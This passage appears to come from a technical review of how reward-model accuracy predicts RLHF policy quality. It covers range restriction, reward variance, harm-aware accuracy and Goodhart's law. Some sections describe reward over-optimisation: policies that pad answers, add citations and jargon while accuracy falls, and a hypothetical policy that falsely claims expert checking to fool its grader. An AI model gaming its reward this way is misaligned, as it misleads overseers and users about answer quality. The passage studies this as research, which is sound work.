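Frick and colleagues used the nine policies to compare 12 metrics. Some of these metrics measure whether a reward model ranks whole language models in the same order as people do, and they had almost no correlation with the outcome of training. For example, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B's ranking of 20 language models on the harder prompts had a Spearman correlation of 0.95 with the human ranking, but it agreed with only 56.6% of individual votes, and the policy trained with it was no better than the starting model. InternLM2-7B-Reward was worse at ranking models (0.76) but better on individual votes (62.1%), and the policy trained with it was the third best. Ranking models involves averaging over thousands of answers, which removes errors that remain when training compares individual answers.

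Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's score on its weakest category of prompts predicted the trained policy's quality better than its average score did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Their explanation is that a policy can exploit a weakness in any domain during training. This is plausible, but with 12 metrics, many categories and nine policies, some combination was likely to correlate well by chance, so the idea needs testing on new reward models.

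Wen and colleagues varied the test pairs themselves. They found that:

- The prompts should resemble those on which the policy will work. For best-of-n on mathematics prompts, accuracy on mathematics had a Spearman correlation of 0.61 with the outcome, against 0.29 for accuracy on chat. PPO did not show this pattern. Accuracy on mathematics had a correlation of only 0.15 with the PPO outcome on mathematics, perhaps because PPO trains on all kinds of prompt at once and they affect one another. The PPO correlation also weakened steadily as GPT-4o reworded more of the test prompts.
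- Using answers from the policy itself made less difference than one might expect. With pairs written by the starting policy, the correlation was 0.65 for PPO, compared with 0.61 for the original RewardBench pairs and 0.53 to 0.60 for pairs written by three other models. For best-of-n it was lower than with the original pairs, at 0.64 against 0.75.
- The quality of the answers in each pair mattered more than which model wrote them. Accuracy predicted PPO results best when the test compared very good answers with middling ones, and best-of-n results when it compared middling answers with poor ones. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO pushes the policy further towards high-reward answers, so mistakes among those answers do more damage.
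- More answers per prompt helped a little. Going from two answers to five raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. When they held the number of human comparisons fixed, the benefit shrank for best-of-n and practically disappeared for PPO.

They also tested calibration error, which compares the win probabilities implied by the score margins with how often the higher-scoring answer is better. It had almost no correlation with the outcome (0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO).

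### Can a less accurate score train a better policy?

In individual cases, a less accurate reward model can train a better policy, as the PPO runs with Tulu showed. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) goes further and claims that moderately accurate reward models train better language models than highly accurate ones do.

Chen and colleagues trained policies from three sizes of T5, an older family of language models, with about 60 million to 770 million parameters. The policies wrote long answers to ambiguous factual questions, and separate reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness. To vary the reward models' accuracy, the researchers stopped training them after anywhere from two to several thousand steps. Accuracies ranged from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. The researchers trained the policies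 with PPO until the KL divergence passed a threshold, then scored the results with three other reward models. For each of the three qualities and every policy size, the best policy came from a reward model of intermediate accuracy.

The study's design makes this result weaker evidence than the title suggests. The judges were only 70% to 78% accurate, about the same as the best reward models being tested. A judge with systematic errors may favour a policy for reasons unrelated to quality. Accuracy here also means the share of correct classifications, so a model that has learned nothing can score high if one label is much more common than the other. That may be why no factuality reward model scored below 64%.

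Chance could also explain which reward model produces the best policy. If 20 reward models were equally good for training and their results differed only by chance, the most accurate one would produce the best policy one time in 20. Usually, the best policy would come from a model somewhere in the middle of the accuracy ranking. Ruling this out would require repeated runs, or at least confidence intervals, and the paper's main text has neither.

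Stopping a reward model's training early changes the size and spread of its rewards as well as its accuracy. Chen and colleagues found that the best reward model for relevance gave higher and more variable rewards than the most accurate one. For factuality, the best model's rewards were higher but less variable, and for completeness they were lower but more variable. These results don't point to any single advantage of moderate accuracy. The experiment gives some support to the claim that the most accurate checkpoint need not be the best one for training, but it doesn't give developers a reason to aim for a less accurate score. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they used one dataset, one family of policies and one reward model architecture.

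Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *Personalized RewardBench*, though their data are just as limited. They call accuracy on their benchmark "a faithful predictor" of how a reward model will steer a policy. The benchmark pairs two generally good answers, only one of which meets a particular user's needs. They used six reward models for best-of-16 and for PPO on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small policy, and a larger language model judged whether the outputs met each user's criteria.

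The Spearman correlations behind this claim are 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. Ma and colleagues also tried two other personalised test sets, which gave lower correlations, between 0.03 and 0.14. But randomly ordering six items gives a correlation of 0.37 or more about a quarter of the time. They defend the rankings by noting that each accuracy figure comes from roughly a thousand pairs. This makes the individual accuracies fairly precise, but there are still only six reward models to compare.

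They also report values of 0.92 and 0.93 on NDCG, a measure of ranking agreement that gives most weight to the top places. These values are much less impressive than they sound, because with six models and the paper's formula, any ordering that puts the right model first gets at least 0.90, even if the other five are in reverse order.

The least accurate reward model, InternLM2-1.8B, was right on 54% of pairs, close to chance, yet it trained the second-best policy (0.329, against 0.333 for the best). Two reward models with accuracies of about 66% and 67% left the policy worse than it was before training. The PPO correlation between accuracy and policy quality depends heavily on InternLM2-1.8B. It is 0.37 across all six reward models and 0.90 across the other five.

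### Why the correlations differ

A correlation depends on which scores are in the comparison. Suppose that policy quality rises with accuracy along a straight line, with the same amount of scatter everywhere. If the correlation is r in a varied collection of scores, and we keep only a subset whose accuracies have u times the original standard deviation, the expected correlation in the subset is

r_subset = u·r / √(1 − r² + u²r²).

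A correlation of 0.87 falls to 0.66 if the spread of scores halves, and to 0.40 if it shrinks to a quarter. Statisticians call this *range restriction*. The relation between accuracy and quality stays the same, but the scatter hides more of it when the scores are similar.

Malik and colleagues published results for each PPO run, so their 17 reward models allow a direct check. Across all 17, the correlation between benchmark score and best-of-16 performance is 0.91. Removing the three flipped-label models reduces the spread of benchmark scores to 36% of its original value. The range-restriction formula then predicts a correlation of 0.63, and the actual figure is 0.65. Range restriction therefore explains almost all of the drop.

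For PPO, the correlation between accuracy and policy quality is 0.72 over all 17 runs. Without the flipped-label models, the formula predicts a correlation of 0.35, but the actual figure is −0.72, so the formula explains only part of the drop. The negative sign comes mainly from the five mismatched reward models, which have high benchmark scores but poor training results. Among the nine matched models the correlation is −0.26, but their policies score within 1.2 points of one another, so there is very little variation to predict.

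Wen and colleagues saw a similar effect when they varied their reward models in other ways. Accuracy correlated much more weakly with best-of-n results among reward models trained on different amounts of the data than among those built from Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They suspect the reward models in the first group were too alike. In a further test with public reward models, RewardBench accuracy correlated positively with best-of-32 results on MT-Bench, a set of questions whose answers GPT-4o graded. But reward models with similar accuracy still gave different results.

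Deliberate corruption probably inflates the correlation in a second way. Flipping labels at random damages a score more or less everywhere, so its accuracy on any reasonable set of pairs will fall along with its value for training. Competing reward models from different developers are more likely to differ in *where* they go wrong, which an average accuracy doesn't show. (Even with random flips, Wen and colleagues found some policies that did not fit a model in which the proxy is the gold reward plus random noise.)

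How well accuracy predicts the quality of the trained policy also depends on the optimisation method. Best-of-n can only return answers that the starting policy already produces, and like accuracy, it depends only on how the reward model ranks answers. PPO also depends on the size of the rewards, and it can move the policy to answers unlike those in any test set. The DPO experiment with human votes falls between the two, because it changed the policy but used a fixed set of answers from the starting policy. Accuracy predicted best-of-n results better than PPO results in the experiments by Wen and colleagues and by Malik and colleagues. The six reward models of Ma and colleagues showed a small difference in the other direction, well within what chance would produce.

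### How old is the evidence?

The experiments date from 2024 to 2026, but the trained policies all have at most 8 billion parameters and are no newer than the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 generations, both from 2024. The advantage of best-of-n over PPO has appeared with Llama 3 and again with a Llama 3.1 derivative. Ivison and colleagues found the levelling-off among decent reward models, and Malik and colleagues found it again a year later. Wen and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the policy when they repeated their finding about more answers per prompt. The evidence from human votes and the evidence that mismatched reward models do harm each come from a single starting policy. The claim that moderate accuracy is best rests on T5, which was already several years old in 2024.

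Current policies are much stronger than those in the study, and most of their answers to ordinary prompts are good. Malik and colleagues excluded stronger models for that reason, so their correlation of 0.87 may not hold for current policies.

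## Why can an accurate score be a poor teacher?

Accuracy may predict PPO results less well than best-of-n results partly because policy gradient moves the policy by an amount that depends on the gaps between scores and on how often the policy gives each answer. An accurate score can therefore train a policy very slowly, or push it towards mediocre answers first, even if the policy never finds a flaw to exploit. (Over-optimisation, where it does find one, is a separate problem.)

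### Reward variance

*Reward variance* measures how widely the score spreads over the answers that a policy is likely to give. If V(x) is the policy's average score on prompt x, then

variance = average over y drawn from π of (r(x, y) − V(x))².

The variance of the score under the policy equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two answers drawn independently from the policy. So an answer that the policy almost never gives adds almost nothing to the variance, even if its score is far from the rest.

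To see why variance matters, take the simplest possible policy, in which every answer has its own adjustable number, called a logit. An answer's probability is e raised to its logit, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all answers. If training follows the exact gradient of the average score, each logit changes at the rate

π(y) × (r(y) − V).

When all the likely answers score close to the average, the second factor is tiny for each of them. A rare answer may score very differently, but its first factor is tiny. In both cases, training changes the model very little.

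In a real language model, answers share parameters, but low variance in the scores still limits the gradient. The gradient is the average of (r(y) − V) × ∇ log π(y) over answers sampled from the policy, where r(y) is the score of answer y, V is the average score, and π(y) is the probability of that answer. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the gradient's length is at most the standard deviation of the scores times the root-mean-square length of ∇ log π(y). When the scores vary little, the training objective is nearly flat around the starting policy.

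A small initial gradient would do little harm if it grew quickly. Razin and colleagues proved that it can't, because low variance also makes the higher derivatives small. Their lower bound on the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is

time ≥ C × (average variance over the training prompts at the start)^(−1/3).

The bound holds whether we measure the gain in proxy or gold reward. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times as long. The actual slowdown can be much larger. Without a KL penalty, dividing every score by 1,000 makes exact-gradient training take 1,000 times as long, while the bound guarantees only a factor of 100 because the variance is a million times smaller.

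The theorem shows how the minimum training time scales, but it doesn't predict a number of training steps, because the bound depends on a constant C. C shrinks with the square of the maximum output length, so for outputs of up to 512 tokens (words or word fragments), that factor alone divides the bound by more than 260,000. C also depends on how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters, and that sensitivity could in principle grow during training and make up for low variance.

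### A perfect ranking that hardly trains

A better starting policy for the egg question gives the full answer A 20% of the time, the terse answer B 40%, the rambling answer C 40%, and the wrong answer D so rarely that we can leave it out of the calculations. The gold reward ranks the answers A, B, C, D. The "coarse" score below ranks them in the same order and puts D about three points below the others, but it hardly separates A, B and C. The "lopsided" score ranks A first but gets every comparison among B, C and D wrong.

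| | Policy | Gold reward | Coarse score | Lopsided score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 20% | 2 | 0.02 | 2 |
| Answer B | 40% | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Answer C | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Answer D | almost 0% | −1 | −3 | 0.2 |
| Accuracy over the six pairs | | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Reward variance | | 0.56 | 0.000056 | 0.61 |
| Initial rate of gain in gold reward | | 0.166 | 0.0017 | 0.104 |

The last row follows from the rule for logits, which makes the average gold reward rise at a rate equal to the sum, over the answers, of π(y)² × (score minus average score) × (gold reward minus average gold reward). At the start of training, the lopsided score improves the policy about 63 times as fast as the coarse one, although it does no better than chance on the accuracy test. On the answers the policy gives, the coarse score equals the gold reward divided by 100, so training on it without a KL penalty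 takes 100 times as long as training on the gold reward.

Razin and colleagues proved a general version of this. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate score with which training takes arbitrarily long to achieve a given gain in gold reward. There is also a much less accurate score with which the same gain takes time at most of order 1/π₀(y), where y is some sufficiently good output. The second score's accuracy can be as low as 2 divided by the number of possible outputs, which is 50% in our four-answer example and practically zero for real text. The scores are built much as in the table. The first puts all outputs in the correct order but keeps their scores within a narrow band, while the second gives one good output a high score and puts the rest in the wrong order.

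This theorem covers only policies with a separate logit for each output. "Fast" is also relative, since 1/π₀(y) is enormous for any exact paragraph of text. In the full version, there are both slow and fast scores at almost every level of accuracy, so accuracy alone can't determine how quickly a score will train a policy. The theorem doesn't imply that accuracy is bad for training.

Best-of-n does not have this problem. Razin and colleagues also proved that a perfectly accurate score is always optimal for it. With the coarse score and four draws, best-of-n returns A whenever at least one draw is A, which happens 59% of the time.

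The obvious remedy is to multiply the coarse score by 100. With exact gradients this would work, but real training estimates the gradient from a few samples. If the true gradient is close to zero, the estimate may be mostly noise, and multiplying the rewards multiplies the noise as well. Razin and colleagues tried rescaling in preliminary experiments and it did not change their results. Their optimiser, Adam, may be another reason, because it divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. Multiplying all rewards by one number then changes little except the relative weight of the KL penalty. What such a multiplication cannot fix is a score that spreads widely on some prompts and hardly at all on others. (GRPO rescales the rewards for each prompt separately, which does address that.)

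### Six scores for one Pythia model

Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the gold reward. Their starting policy was Pythia-2.8B, an older open language model that they first fine-tuned on example answers. They trained five reward models on gold-labelled pairs of answers to about 33,000 prompts. The five differed in how many prompts came with pairs of the policy's own answers. The remaining prompts had pairs written by other models.

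They made a sixth score from the gold reward itself. For half of the prompts used in policy training, they multiplied the gold reward by 0.001. The new score still ranks the answers to every prompt in the same order as the gold reward, so it is perfectly accurate, but on those prompts all the answers get nearly the same score. They then put all the scores on a common scale and trained the policy with RLOO on about 8,000 prompts, three times for each score.

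| Score | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

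The common scale gives each score a variance of 1 across 5,000 answers pooled from 500 prompts, so each figure in the variance column is roughly the share of total variance that lies between answers to the same prompt. For the gold reward, that share is only about a quarter. The rest comes from differences between prompts, which a policy gradient with a per-prompt baseline cannot use.

Reward variance predicted how fast the policy learned. Across the six scores, it had a Pearson correlation of 0.98 with the rise in proxy reward after one pass through the prompts, and 0.83 with the rise in gold reward. Accuracy correlated negatively with the rise in gold reward, at −0.28 when measured on the policy's own answers and −0.51 on other models' answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the rise in gold reward, at 0.94. In the first couple of passes, training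 on one of the learned scores raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. With longer training this advantage faded, because the gold reward levelled off sooner under the learned scores and could start to fall. Policies trained on the more accurate scores typically reached a given gold reward with a smaller KL divergence from the starting policy.

These correlations rest on six data points, one of them artificial, and they separate variance from accuracy less cleanly than they seem to. Among the five trained reward models, variance and accuracy on the policy's own answers rise together almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.999, so either could explain the differences between the five. Only the shrunken gold reward breaks this pattern. It ranks answers perfectly but has almost no spread on half the prompts, a combination no ordinary training procedure would produce.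 It also did less badly than the theorem might suggest. The published rank correlations imply that after one pass it came fifth of the six in gold reward, ahead of the reward model trained with no on-policy pairs, and that the half-and-half reward model came first.

The experiment is good evidence that a perfect ranking doesn't guarantee fast training. It is weaker evidence that variance is what distinguishes one ordinary reward model from another, although Razin and colleagues found the same pattern with a smaller Pythia model, with different fine-tuning data, with another gold reward and with another way of setting the scale.

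### The same score with a different policy

A score's variance depends on the policy as well as the score. Suppose a weak policy gives the egg answers A, B, C and D with probabilities of 10%, 20%, 20% and 50%. The coarse score has a variance of 2.26 for this policy, about 40,000 times its variance for the better policy, because half the answers are now awful and the score distinguishes those well from the rest. Training on the score would quickly stop the weak policy from answering "twenty minutes" (D). Once D had become rare, the variance would collapse and progress would almost stop, while the policy would still be choosing more or less at random among the other three answers.

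The corresponding theorem uses two good outputs and two scores. Each score gives a high reward to a different one of these outputs and the same low reward to everything else. A policy that sometimes produces the first output learns quickly from the score that rewards it and hardly at all from the other score. The reverse is true for a policy that sometimes produces the second output. All these policies start with the same average gold reward, so the difference in learning speed isn't due to one policy starting out better than another.

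Razin and colleagues also trained several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies with four public reward models, whose scores on the original RewardBench ran from 65.4 to 90.9. The reward model that led to the highest gold reward differed between policies and was not always the most accurate one. High variance did not ensure a high gold reward either. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in proxy reward, but it was inaccurate, and the gold reward did not rise correspondingly.

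Low variance might also help explain why Malik and colleagues got poor PPO results with mismatched reward models. On many prompts, those models may have given the Tulu policy's answers scores that were too close together. Anyone with the reward models could check this with little compute by scoring a few answers per prompt.

### How a mediocre answer can trap training

High variance at the start does not guarantee fast training. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) studied which answers gain probability during training. Their main idea follows from the rule for logits, under which an answer's logit grows in proportion to both its probability and its advantage. The logit of a common answer that is slightly better than average can therefore grow faster than that of a rare, excellent one.

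One simulation has five possible answers. The best has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 5%. A mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 50%. Three bad answers share the remaining 45% and each have a reward of −1. The average reward is 0.05 + 0.40 − 0.45 = 0. The best answer's logit grows at 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, while the mediocre answer's grows at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, eight times as fast. Because probabilities must add up to one, the mediocre answer's faster growth makes the best answer less likely at first.

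Soon the policy gives the mediocre answer nearly every time. Suppose its probability has reached 99%, with the best answer at 0.1% and the bad ones at 0.9%. The average reward is now 0.784, so the best answer's logit grows at a rate of 0.001 × 0.216, or about 0.0002. Training will eventually reach the best answer, but it will take a very long time.

Changing the mediocre answer's reward from 0.8 to −1 makes the reward seriously wrong, since it rates a decent answer no better than the worst. But the change also lowers the average reward to −0.9, which leaves only the best answer above average, and that answer's logit grows at 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095 from the start. In the simulations, the policy moved straight to the best answer. The wrong reward also has a lower starting variance (0.19, against 0.82 for the correct one). The correct reward trains slowly because its variance collapses later, when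 the policy has concentrated on the mediocre answer, so measuring variance at the start would not reveal the problem.

Shang and colleagues therefore sort errors in a score by their effect on training.

| Error in the score | Usual effect on the gold reward |
|---|---|
| A bad answer scores above the best one | Harmful: the policy may learn to give the bad answer |
| A common bad answer scores above average but below the best one | Harmful: the policy may get stuck on it for a long time |
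| An answer has the wrong score, but the score is below the policy's average | Benign, unless the answer is the best one: it loses probability anyway |
| An answer that the policy almost never gives has the wrong score | Benign: the error hardly affects the updates |
| A common mediocre answer scores low | Beneficial: the policy moves past it to better answers |

An accuracy test would count all five as the same kind of mistake. The lopsided egg score has two benign ones, since it overrates D, which the policy almost never gives and which still scores below the policy's average.

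The central theorem compares the two cases in the simulation as the best answer becomes rarer. If the best answer starts with probability p, training on the correct reward takes a time of at least order p^(−14/13), while training with the mediocre answer marked down takes at most order 1/p. The guaranteed ratio between these times grows without limit as p shrinks, but only as p^(−1/13), so the best answer has to become ten trillion times rarer for the guaranteed ratio to grow tenfold. The theorem proves that the trap exists, but the simulations are better evidence that it can matter at ordinary probabilities.

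The mathematics makes three large simplifications. It assumes a linear softmax policy, in which each answer's logit is a weighted sum of fixed features of that answer. It uses exact gradients, although the simulations gave similar results with sampled ones. It also uses only one prompt, so learning on one question cannot help or hurt another.

The main theorem also assumes that the answers share no features, so raising one logit does not change the others. This assumption is doubtful for language. The egg answers A and B both begin with "six minutes", so training that favours B would probably make A more likely too. Shang and colleagues show that when the best and the mediocre answer have similar features, the mediocre one need not block progress, and giving it a decent reward may even be necessary. When their features oppose each other, the delay gets longer and the policy may never reach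 the best answer.

There is some evidence that the trap occurs in real language models, from a test that used automatic checks instead of a learned score. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to satisfy two constraints at once, such as starting the response with a verb. One version of the reward gave half a point for each constraint, and the other gave a full point only when the response met both. When one constraint was much easier than the other at the start, partial credit could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while the all-or-nothing reward could lead it to learn both. But the all-or-nothing reward succeeded in only about half the runs, and in the rest the model learned neither constraint. With some other unequal pairs, partial credit worked well. These results show only that the effect of partial credit depends on what the model can already do.

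### Harm-aware accuracy

If some misrankings do no harm, an accuracy measure could leave them out. Shang and colleagues propose *harm-aware accuracy*, which for labelled pairs is the share with

r(x, y⁻) < max( r(x, y⁺), V̄(x) ),

where V̄(x) is the average score of a sample of the policy's own answers to the prompt. They used ten answers per prompt. Suppose that the policy's answers average 1.0, the preferred answer in a labelled pair scores 0.3 and the dispreferred one scores 0.6. Ordinary accuracy counts a mistake. Harm-aware accuracy does not, because the dispreferred answer is below average and training will tend to make it less likely anyway.

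The measure can be too lenient. If a test set contains mostly weak answers, a score could get 100% by placing every dispreferred answer below the policy's average, even if it ordered each pair at random. The measure also doesn't penalize a score for putting an excellent answer below average, which would slow training.

To test it, Shang and colleagues trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, repeating every combination three times. The language models came from the Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 families and had 1 to 3 billion parameters. Training used RLOO for two passes over about 10,000 prompts, and ArmoRM was again the gold reward. For each language model, they calculated the Spearman correlation between the reward models' accuracy and the rise in gold reward. They also calculated how much of the best available gain a developer would lose by picking the most accurate reward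 model.

Harm-aware accuracy usually did better than ordinary accuracy on both counts, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 for every variant, and some were negative. Giving more weight to pairs that the policy was likely to produce did not consistently help. The results were similar with a different gold reward, different prompts and a GPT model as judge. When Shang and colleagues measured accuracy on RewardBench 2 instead of the training prompts, accuracy predicted the outcome much less well, and the correlations were negative.

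With only 13 reward models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.56 to be significant at the usual 5% level. None of these correlations did, so the advantage of the harm-aware version on any single language model may be noise. Its advantage across most settings is somewhat more persuasive, though the settings share many of the same reward models. Range restriction is a less plausible explanation for these weak correlations than for those among the decent reward models in earlier experiments, because the 11 reward models with published RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 30.6 to 84.1. Shang and colleagues suggest that rankings may contain too little information about the gold reward for any measure of this type to work well.

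### Discriminators that are too good

A related problem arises in generative adversarial networks (GANs), where one network generates images and another, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that an image is real. In the original formulation, the generator learns by minimising log(1 − D), whose slope with respect to the discriminator's logit is −D. If the discriminator becomes so accurate that it gives generated images a probability of 0.001, the slope is 0.001 in size and the generator receives almost no signal. Goodfellow and colleagues noted this in their 2014 paper on GANs and suggested maximising log D instead, which has a slope of 0.999 at the same point. Arjovsky and Bottou later proved that when real and generated images hardly overlap, a perfect discriminator exists and the original signal vanishes as the trained discriminator approaches it. They also found that updates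 from the log D version can be very unstable.

The parallel with learned scores is loose, because a GAN generator receives gradients that pass through the discriminator, whereas policy gradient uses only the score's value. Adversarial imitation learning is closer, because it uses a discriminator as a reward. In *TAD*, Zhu and Wang (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model to imitate a more capable teacher model at picking up objects and placing them on a plate. Their discriminator learned to tell the teacher's behaviour from the student's, and the student received higher rewards for behaviour that looked more like the teacher's.

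In the first version, the discriminator's accuracy approached 0.998 within a few steps, yet the student succeeded in 25.4% of trials, no better than the 26.2% it started with. The reward in that version was −log(1 − D), which gives 0.001 to behaviour with D = 0.001 and 0.010 to behaviour with D = 0.01, so a tenfold difference in D changes the reward by only 0.009. This may not fully explain the failure, because the training method, as Zhu and Wang describe it, divides rewards by their spread within each group of attempts, which would enlarge such small differences. A more basic problem is that the accuracy of 0.998 was measured on comparisons between teacher and student, while the student learns from comparisons among its own attempts. A discriminator can tell teacher from student almost perfectly and still be useless for ranking the student's attempts, much as a reward model can recognise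 a strong language model's style without being able to rank that model's answers.

Making the discriminator less accurate did not help by itself. In the second version, its accuracy was between 0.7 and 0.8, and the student still succeeded about 26% of the time. A later version with different inputs and a different reward formula had an accuracy of about 0.78, and the student succeeded 26.2% of the time. Zhu and Wang then kept that discriminator setup and raised the student's learning rate from 0.000002 to 0.00005, and the student's success rate rose to 68.8%.

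The versions differed in several settings, and Zhu and Wang warn against reading them as controlled comparisons. All the versions that failed used a learning rate of at most 0.00001, so the first version may have failed partly because the student would have learned too slowly from any reward. Repeating that version at the higher learning rate would show how much of the failure was due to the discriminator.

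## Why does true quality rise and then fall as optimisation continues?

A score that trains a policy quickly can still make the policy's answers worse. When developers optimise hard against a learned score, the gold reward often rises, levels off and then falls, while the proxy reward keeps rising. The usual explanation for this over-optimisation is Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it for control.

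How much of an improvement is real, and whether quality has to fall at all, depend on the kind of error in the score, so we can't infer either from the law alone.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four mechanisms, which often occur together.

*Regressional Goodhart* occurs because selecting for a high score also selects for noise in the score. Suppose a policy writes 100 equally good answers to the egg question, and a reward model scores them slightly differently because of accidents of wording. The highest-scoring answer then wins by luck. If the answers also differ in quality, the winner will usually be better than average, but its score will overstate how much better. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the most fundamental variant, because no inexact measure can avoid it.

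*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when optimisation reaches outputs where the usual relation between score and quality no longer holds. Gao and colleagues use length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data, the reward model may learn to reward length without limit, and the policy can then write answers far longer than any in the data. They had seen trained policies do this in other experiments, even when a short answer would have been better. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal errors to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Extremal errors are harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply outside the familiar range.

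*Causal Goodhart* occurs when the optimiser changes something that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative. Similarly, adding citations to a wrong legal answer doesn't correct it, even though good legal answers cite sources. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model that, after training on a proxy reward, cited more sources, used more legal jargon and wrote 86 more words per answer, while its accuracy on 320 held-out examples fell by 43 percentage points.

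*Adversarial Goodhart* requires an agent with goals of its own. A capable policy might work out what sort of model is grading it and falsely state that an expert has checked the answer. Gao and colleagues thought their GPT-3-series models were too weak to do this, and warned that their results might not hold for models that are strong enough.

### How much of a gain in score is real?

We can calculate the regressional case exactly if we make some assumptions. Suppose that for a given prompt

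score = true quality + noise,

where quality and noise are independent and both follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution over the starting policy's outputs. Let ρ be the correlation between score and quality, which is 1 if there is no noise.

To get from ρ to accuracy, draw two outputs and take the difference in their quality and the difference in their scores. These two differences are also Gaussian, with the same correlation ρ. We can picture them as the projections of one random arrow onto two lines in a plane, where the angle θ between the lines satisfies cos θ = ρ. The arrow is equally likely to point in any direction, and the projections have opposite signs for a share θ/π of the directions. Opposite signs mean that the score ranks the pair wrongly, so

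accuracy = 1 − θ/π = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

The same formula follows from two known facts about Kendall's tau, a measure of rank agreement. Tau equals twice the pairwise accuracy minus one, as *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024) shows. For Gaussian variables, tau also equals (2/π) arcsin(ρ), a result called Greiner's equality, which *The Climate Extended Risk Model (CERM)* (2021) uses.

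Now suppose that optimisation finds an output whose score is s points above the starting average. Its expected quality is above average by

ρ² × s, where ρ² = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise).

Only a share ρ² of the gain in score is therefore real, and the rest is luck. The table gives this share for several accuracies, along with the average gains from best-of-100, in standard deviations of true quality.

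| Accuracy | ρ | Real share of the gain, ρ² | Gain in score, best-of-100 | Gain in quality, best-of-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.16 | 0.02 | 16.0 | 0.4 |
| 65% | 0.45 | 0.21 | 5.5 | 1.1 |
| 75% | 0.71 | 0.50 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 85% | 0.89 | 0.79 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The noisiest scores rise the most under selection, because noise widens the spread of scores and selection picks from the top. A developer who compared two reward models by how much each one's own score rose would therefore choose the worse one. Selecting with a score that has 65% accuracy still gives 45% of the quality gain from perfect selection, which is more than its real share of 0.21 suggests, because that fraction is ρ rather than ρ².

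*Embedded Agency* calls the regressional variant of Goodhart's law the easiest to correct, because we can discount the score using Bayes' rule. Multiplying the gain in score by ρ² gives an unbiased forecast of the gain in true quality. But if the noise is equally large for every output, the discount doesn't change the ranking, so the same output is still chosen.

The accuracy in the formula is how often the learned score picks the truly better of two random answers from the policy to the same prompt. Published benchmark scores usually come from other kinds of pairs and noisier labels, so calculating ρ² from one of them would be a mistake.

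### Noise alone does not make quality fall

In the Gaussian model, expected quality always rises with the score. However far the optimiser pushes the score, average quality rises too, though by less. Gao and colleagues point out that the fall in their own experiments must therefore have another cause, either noise of a different shape or another kind of Goodhart effect. (If the errors have heavy tails, so that huge errors are not very rare, optimisation can be useless or even harmful, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove.)

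Wen and colleagues compared the Gaussian model with their best-of-n results for pairs of gold and proxy reward models. They wrote the relation between accuracy and ρ² as an integral and solved it numerically, which gives the same curve as the formula above. Some pairs were outliers. The scaling of the rewards could explain part of the mismatch. They normalised the rewards before dividing the gold gain by the proxy gain, and if that gave both rewards the same spread, the Gaussian model would predict a ratio of ρ instead of ρ². At 75% accuracy, that is 0.71 instead of 0.50.

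Units can't explain the rest of their findings. With one reward model as the gold standard, the gold reward hardly fell as n increased. With another, which they had trained on data with 15% of the labels flipped, the gold reward fell noticeably for nearly every proxy, although the accuracies were similar.

Another test is to swap which of two models is the gold standard. The accuracy stays the same, because if model A orders 80% of answer pairs as model B does, then B also orders 80% as A does. In the Gaussian model, the normalised drop ratio would also stay the same, since it equals ρ in both directions. In Wen and colleagues' results, the accuracies are symmetric but the drop ratios show no clear symmetry.

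### The founding experiment

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure the rise and fall carefully. For their main comparison, they used the gold-model set-up described earlier with a policy of 1.2 billion parameters and 90,000 training pairs. They measured distance from the starting policy as d, the square root of the KL divergence, and wrote R for the rise in average gold reward. Two formulas fitted the results:

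best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning with PPO: R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and on the optimisation method. Roughly, α sets how steeply quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down.

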